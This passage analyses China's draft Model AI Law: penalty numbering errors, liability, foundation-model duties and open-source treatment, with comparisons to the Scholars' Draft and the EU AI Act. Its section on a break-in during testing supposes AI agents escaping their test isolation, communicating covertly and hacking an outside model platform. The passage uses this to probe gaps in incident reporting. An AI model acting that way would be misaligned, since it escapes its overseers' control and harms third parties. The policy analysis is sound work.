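The penalty articles also appear to contain several numbering errors. Article 61 covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the chapter on companies' duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50, and Article 51 lists the authority's own tasks. The drafters presumably meant 33 to 50. As written, the authority could not use Article 61 to fine B for skipping the safety tests in Article 33, though it might punish the same failure as poor risk management under Article 38.

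Article 63 sets penalties for working on listed AI without a permit, but it cites Article 32, on requests for clarification, instead of Article 24. A paragraph of Article 64 that is missing from the English version cites Article 42 instead of Article 49 on cancelling a filing. These errors could matter in court, because Chinese law treats a penalty without a legal basis as invalid.

Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) summarises the first update without mentioning any corrections. The descriptions accompanying versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't discuss article numbers either, so it is unclear whether the drafters have corrected the errors.

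Correcting the numbers would still leave two problems. The fine for working without a permit is up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no flat amount, so a start-up with no revenue that year would pay nothing. And a company that refuses to file could be fined RMB 1 million, while Article 64 caps the fine for lying in a filing at RMB 100,000.

### Compensation, leniency and the safe harbour

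If the child at C is injured, the family can seek compensation from A or B under Article 66. On the most natural reading, the family must show that the AI caused the injury and that the company breached one of its duties under the law. The company must then pay unless it proves it was not at fault. This helps the family because the companies hold the logs and test results. But a family that can prove a breach has usually already proved most of what it would need to show fault. The Personal Information Protection Law helps claimants more, since it presumes fault once a company's handling of personal information has caused harm. Article 66 could do the same if the drafters removed the requirement to prove a breach.

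B might defend itself much as a chatbot company did in a recent Chinese case. According to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), a legal newspaper, a user surnamed Liang sued the company for RMB 9,999 after its general chatbot gave wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised to pay RMB 100,000 if it was wrong. The court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding declaration and that the promise did not bind the company. A promise from B's chatbot to compensate the family would not bind B either. The company also argued that it had taken due care and that Liang had suffered no actual loss. Under Article 66, B would have to prove that it was not at fault.

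Article 66 applies the same rule to every product, whether or not it is on the negative list. Chinese scholars disagree about this. The rival Scholars' Draft, as Wang and colleagues describe it, presumes fault only for critical AI and requires claimants to prove it in other cases. *Identifying the Responsible Parties and Assigning Liability for AI Applications* proposes a three-level scale, with liability regardless of fault for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for the rest. Xu Rongling (2025), in *Conflicts and Corrections in the Attribution Logic of Tort Liability Legislation for Artificial Intelligence*, rejects such scales because they confuse administrative law with the law of compensation. Xu would base liability on the kind of right harmed.

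Xu's objection is persuasive for the Model AI Law in particular. Officials would base the negative list partly on national security and the economy, and it would be odd if a child's claim depended on whether they had listed medical chatbots. A single rule would avoid this problem. There is still a good case for liability regardless of fault when AI causes bodily injury, because B can insure against rare errors more easily than a family can bear the cost.

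The draft does not specify how A and B should share the compensation. Dorwart expected the new roles to raise questions about how to divide liability in commercial contracts, because the roles differ from those in data protection law. The misplaced decimal point is A's mistake, so B would want a contract that lets it recover the money from A. If the error harmed many patients, prosecutors and consumer organisations could also sue in the public interest under Article 67.

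Under Article 69, if an evaluation finds a company's compliance programme effective, the authority must treat the breach as minor and impose no penalty. In criminal cases, prosecutors may decide against arrest or prosecution, or recommend a lighter sentence, after a similar evaluation. Wang and colleagues present the exemptions as a way to let developers innovate without disproportionate fear of punishment. The exemptions give B a reason to invest in compliance before anything goes wrong, but Article 69 has no exception for serious harm and does not specify who carries out the evaluation. B could avoid a fine after several deaths if its programme passed. Limiting the exemption to the ordinary tier of penalties would preserve much of the incentive. The exemption does not affect the family's claim for compensation.

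Zhou and colleagues describe version 3.0's safe harbour for generative AI as balancing innovation and accountability, particularly where the cause of harm is uncertain or several parties share responsibility. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes an updated proposal, probably version 3.0, that would strengthen the safe harbour for providers' "infringement liability". The usual Chinese term for infringement, *qinquan*, covers both copyright violations and civil wrongs in general, including bodily injury, so it is unclear whether the safe harbour would affect the family's claim.

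China's existing safe harbour for online platforms generally protects a platform that removes unlawful content promptly after a complaint. A similar rule could work for a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted article. But it would be unfair to a child who had already received the wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice, because correcting the chatbot would not undo the injury. An official bill should therefore exclude bodily injury from the safe harbour.

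## Foundation models and serious or large-scale risks

A fault in a foundation model can affect every product that other companies build on it. Article 43 therefore gives developers of foundation models six extra duties, whether or not the model is on the negative list. Some of the draft's other safeguards against serious harm apply only to products on that list.

### The six duties in Article 43

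The draft does not define a foundation model or set a minimum size. Its lead author, Zhou Hui, describes one in *Platform Governance of Safety Risks in AI Foundation Models* (2024) as a deep-learning model that developers train on large amounts of raw data and can then adapt to many tasks. The paper cites a count of more than 330 such models worldwide by April 2024. Under this description, a small language model built by a university team would count, and the team would owe the same duties as A. B might owe them too, if it tuned A's model but kept it general enough for many tasks.

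The drafters seem to have taken much of Article 43 from Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires large internet platforms to set fair rules, cut off serious violators, set up a mainly external supervisory body and publish social responsibility reports. Qiheng Chen, in the DigiChina forum, saw Article 43 as recognising that foundation model companies are "gate-keepers" for everyone who builds on their models. But Article 58 covers only important platforms with huge numbers of users and complex businesses, and Article 43 has no such condition. The comparison with these platforms therefore fits a large company much better than a university team.

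The developer must prevent, monitor and deal with risks to national security, the public interest, people's rights and economic order. To comply, it could list the main dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking, test for each and name someone who can stop a training run. The article does not specify which dangers to test for or how much risk is too much.

**Model and data management.** A could keep a register of model versions, record where its training data came from and limit who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The article does not mention protecting the weights, although a thief who had them could run the model without A's controls. Like the risk management duty, this one refers to national regulations for the details.

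**Rules of use.** A must set open and fair rules for the companies that use its model. The English version refers to the obligations of developers and providers "of the foundation model", but the Chinese text means those who *use* it, such as B. A could comply by publishing terms that require B to test medical advice before release. The same clause forbids A from abusing a dominant market position, for example by overcharging B after launching its own medical chatbot. The Anti-Monopoly Law already forbids such abuse, so this ban adds little unless regulators explain how to measure dominance in the market for models.

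A must help other developers and providers meet their duties. For example, if B needed test results for its audit, A would have to help. This duty has no exception for trade secrets, and the article does not specify how much detail A must give or how quickly.

**Cutting off violators.** If B seriously breaks the law, A must stop serving it or take other necessary measures. A would have to judge for itself what counts as serious, even though it might compete with B, and B has no right to a warning or an appeal. Since A could be fined for failing to act, it might cut B off too readily, and clinic C would then suddenly lose its chatbot. The duty applies only to violators that are developers or providers, so A would not have to cut off a person who used its model directly to write malicious software.

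Under the draft, a foundation model developer must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. The developer could comply by appointing four professors and three of its own managers. The draft does not specify who chooses or pays the members, and it gives them no right to see documents, question staff or stop a release.

The article also requires an annual social responsibility report. The Chinese text reads more naturally as requiring the developer to publish it, as platforms do under the privacy law, though Jason Zhou, in the same forum, took it to be the supervisory body's report. The difference matters because a company's account of its own conduct is weaker evidence than an independent body's findings. A developer could satisfy the article with a report on its charity work, since the draft does not specify what the report must contain.

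Version 2.0 keeps the duties on risk, model and data management. According to Zhou Hui, it is also meant to ensure that developers commit the necessary resources to safety. This would help if the authority set a minimum for those resources, because otherwise a company with a very small safety team can comply on paper.

### Human control and grave harm

Article 4's principle of human control binds everyone, but the general fines do not cover it, so a company that broke it could be fined only if it also broke a more specific rule.

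The duty in Article 50 to let humans take over a listed product is such a rule, but it binds only providers. Article 42, which covers developers of listed products, contains no equivalent duty, although the permit conditions include having specialists in human supervision.

Article 51 would also require the authority to monitor AI risks, issue warnings and set up an emergency response system. The decision in a national security review under Article 52 is final, which in Chinese law normally rules out an appeal. Article 28 lets the authority suspend a permit first and revoke it later, a process better suited to a company's recurring faults than to a single catastrophe.

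Article 54 is probably the most useful of these provisions in an emergency. The authority can suspend development or provision that carries considerable risk when it believes harm may follow. It can do this without waiting for an incident, even if the product isn't on the negative list.

Jason Zhou read the provisions on foundation models and human control as addressing "frontier" risks, those posed by the most advanced models, and as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were partly converging. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also finds provisions aimed at frontier AI in the draft and singles out the negative list, which it describes as a list of models that need permission before deployment. The draft is stricter and requires permission before development. Johanna Costigan read the draft differently in the forum, praising its "immediacy" in contrast to Western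 open letters about worst-case scenarios.

Jason Zhou's reading is convincing for Articles 43 and 54, which cover risks from any source, but weaker for the negative list. The harm test in Article 23 covers only attack and misuse, so it omits a system that pursues a goal in a way nobody intended. The duty to let humans take over applies only to systems on that list. A highly autonomous system with no obvious criminal use could therefore be exempt from this duty, which matters most for such systems, unless the authority listed it for its economic importance.

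### A break-in during testing

Suppose A, in Beijing, tests the hacking skills of a model it has not yet released. A runs hundreds of copies of the model as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and believes it has cut them off from one another and from the internet. But the agents start communicating on a message board, and many of them help break into an outside platform where other companies store their models.

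The Model AI Law would apply, because it covers development as well as provision. Article 33 would require A to test the model before release and keep it safe throughout its life, including during the test. But the draft has no specific rule on isolating a dangerous model while testing it.

A's risk management duties under Articles 38 and 43 would also apply. A should have had a way to notice hundreds of agents on a message board that A had not approved. The outside supervisory body could ask what went wrong, but A would not have to report the incident to it.

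If the negative list included models with strong hacking skills, A would have needed a permit before starting development and would have had to carry out a safety assessment during it. Such a model fits the harm test in Article 23 well, because a criminal could do great damage with it. The list might therefore have covered the model for a danger other than the one that materialised.

The rules on incidents would work less well. Article 34 would require A to act immediately and notify the model's providers, but an unreleased model has no providers. Only providers must report to the authority, and A is acting as a developer in the test. A would not have to warn the platform, because the platform is neither a provider nor a user of the model. The takeover rule in Article 50 would not apply either, because it binds only providers.

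The authority could still suspend A's work under Article 54, but it might first hear of the attack from the victim or the press. An official bill could fix this by requiring developers to report any incident that affects outsiders and to warn the victims. It should also require them to isolate risky tests and monitor the isolation.

If A were an American company and ran the test in the United States, the draft would apply only if the break-in had, or might have had, effects in China. A leak of private files that a Chinese company had stored on the platform would probably be enough.

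### When heavier duties begin

The rival Scholars' Draft is clearer about when its heavier duties apply. In Zhang and Yang's English version, "critical AI" includes foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". Compute means the amount of calculation, and parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. The draft leaves the level to be set later but makes clear that small models do not count.

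Developers and providers of critical AI would need a specialised safety team, a named person in charge and an emergency plan. They would also have to assess risks at least once a year and report to the authorities. Unlike version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, the Scholars' Draft requires developers as well as providers to report major incidents, whether or not the AI is critical.

Article 77 of the Scholars' Draft comes closer to addressing systems that act on their own. It requires developers of general-purpose AI to train their systems to act in line with human values ("value alignment") and to report the results of regular safety assessments. The draft defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields, so A's model could already qualify, even though the English version uses the term "AGI", which suggests a future machine with human-like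 intelligence. However, the draft exempts scientific research, and A might argue that a test on an unreleased model was research.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies have heavier duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and must assess and reduce these models' "systemic risks", including new ones (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). A company can check this threshold before release, which is an advantage over a test based on the number of users. But training compute is only a rough measure of danger, because a more efficient method can produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations.

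The EU law is also weaker before release. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), which reproduces the law's text, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly fits an accidental break-in. The law still influences development indirectly, because a company has to prepare for its duties before it releases a powerful model.

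| Text | What triggers the heavier duties | Does it cover A's unreleased model? | Must A report the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law 1.0 | Being a foundation model, or being on the negative list | Yes | Probably not |
| Scholars' Draft | A level of compute, parameters and use, not yet set, or other grounds such as effects on people's lives | Unclear because of the research exemption | Yes, if the draft applies and the incident is major |
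| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | Mostly not | Probably not |

The Model AI Law therefore has the widest reach before release, but it needs a better criterion for when its full set of duties applies. It could apply them all only to models above a threshold of compute or tested capability, and let the authority add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 names loss of human control as a risk, but Article 23 does not. CNCERT/CC, the country's centre for responding to network emergencies, developed the framework with research institutes and companies (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). Because the framework already recognises this risk, an official bill could include it in the harm test without departing from Chinese policy. A few words about harm from a system acting beyond human control would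 be enough.

### Zhou Hui's case for governance by platforms

In the 2024 article, Zhou Hui argues that the companies behind foundation models should do much of the governing themselves. The article calls these companies "platforms" because they connect model developers, application makers and end users. The companies know their models better than officials do, can respond faster, and can protect the products built on a model by repairing it. In one of the article's examples, which resembles B's chatbot, people who use a general conversation model for professional medical advice may misjudge their own health.

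Companies already do some of this work. They run internal safety teams, publish ethical principles, hire outside auditors and attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Zhou Hui wants the law to strengthen these efforts and concedes that they have serious weaknesses:

- Platforms have no legal mandate to govern others, and their outside experts may lack the power and resources to change decisions.
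- Companies interpret principles such as fairness differently.
- Thorough tests need a lot of computing power, which small companies may not be able to afford, and they cannot cover every use.
- Victims struggle to establish who is responsible and to obtain redress.
- Platforms tend to act on problems that threaten their profits or reputation, such as privacy leaks, and to neglect subtle bias.

The concession about outside experts counts against Article 43 in particular, because the article creates a supervisory body without stating its powers. Zhou Hui proposes turning vague principles into legal duties and technical standards, and publishing the results of independent audits. These audits should examine what a company actually does, since an outside check can easily become a formality.

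Zhou Hui would also offer tax relief for spending on safety. Zhou cites a 2023 statement by nearly 20 AI scientists and governance experts that developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and expects this to be a heavy burden. To qualify for the relief, companies would have to follow national standards and disclose their safety work truthfully. They could give the government more detail than the public, which would protect some trade secrets. The proposal is sensible, although tax relief rewards spending whether or not it makes a model safer.

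The case for platform governance is strongest when a company has good commercial reasons to find a fault. For example, a developer wants to know if its model gives wrong doses, because customers may otherwise buy from somebody else. The case is much weaker for a break-in during a private test, because the company that knows most about the incident also has the most to lose by revealing it. Self-governance would work better alongside a duty to report such incidents and a supervisory body that could inspect the records.

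### Open-source models

Chen objected in 2023 that the draft does not treat open-source models differently. Researchers who give models away may not be able to afford ongoing compliance, and free models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant companies. Under version 1.0, the university team with a small model would have to set up an outside supervisory body and publish a yearly report. It would also have to cut off serious violators, which is impossible once they have downloaded the weights.

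This would be stricter than China's existing approach. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports on a *Science* article by researchers led from Tongji University. They describe exemptions for developers who release a model on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or use it only for academic purposes, without offering a public service. The researchers say the Chinese system encourages open-source innovation while controlling safety risks.

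The drafters responded to the problem in later versions. Version 2.0 added details on open-source AI and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). Zhou and colleagues list open-source governance and incentives among the features of version 3.0. The updated proposal that MLex describes, probably version 3.0, would clarify when developers can use copyrighted material to train open-source foundation models. These changes should make open development cheaper and legally safer, but none of the three accounts mentions relief from the duties in Article 43.

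The Scholars' Draft goes much further and exempts free and open-source AI from the law altogether. It also spares providers of open-source foundation models from sharing liability when they fail to stop illegal uses they know about. The EU's law is more cautious. Teichmann attributes its lighter treatment of open models to the developer's loss of control over how others use the weights, and warns that too broad an exception could leave powerful models unregulated.

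Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, which is a good reason to relax their duties after release but makes checks before release more important. A developer could switch off a dangerous model that runs on its own computers, but neither the developer nor the authority could recall weights that thousands of people had copied. An official bill could exempt developers of small open models from the supervisory body and yearly report requirements, and require an independent safety assessment before anyone publishes the weights of a highly capable model.
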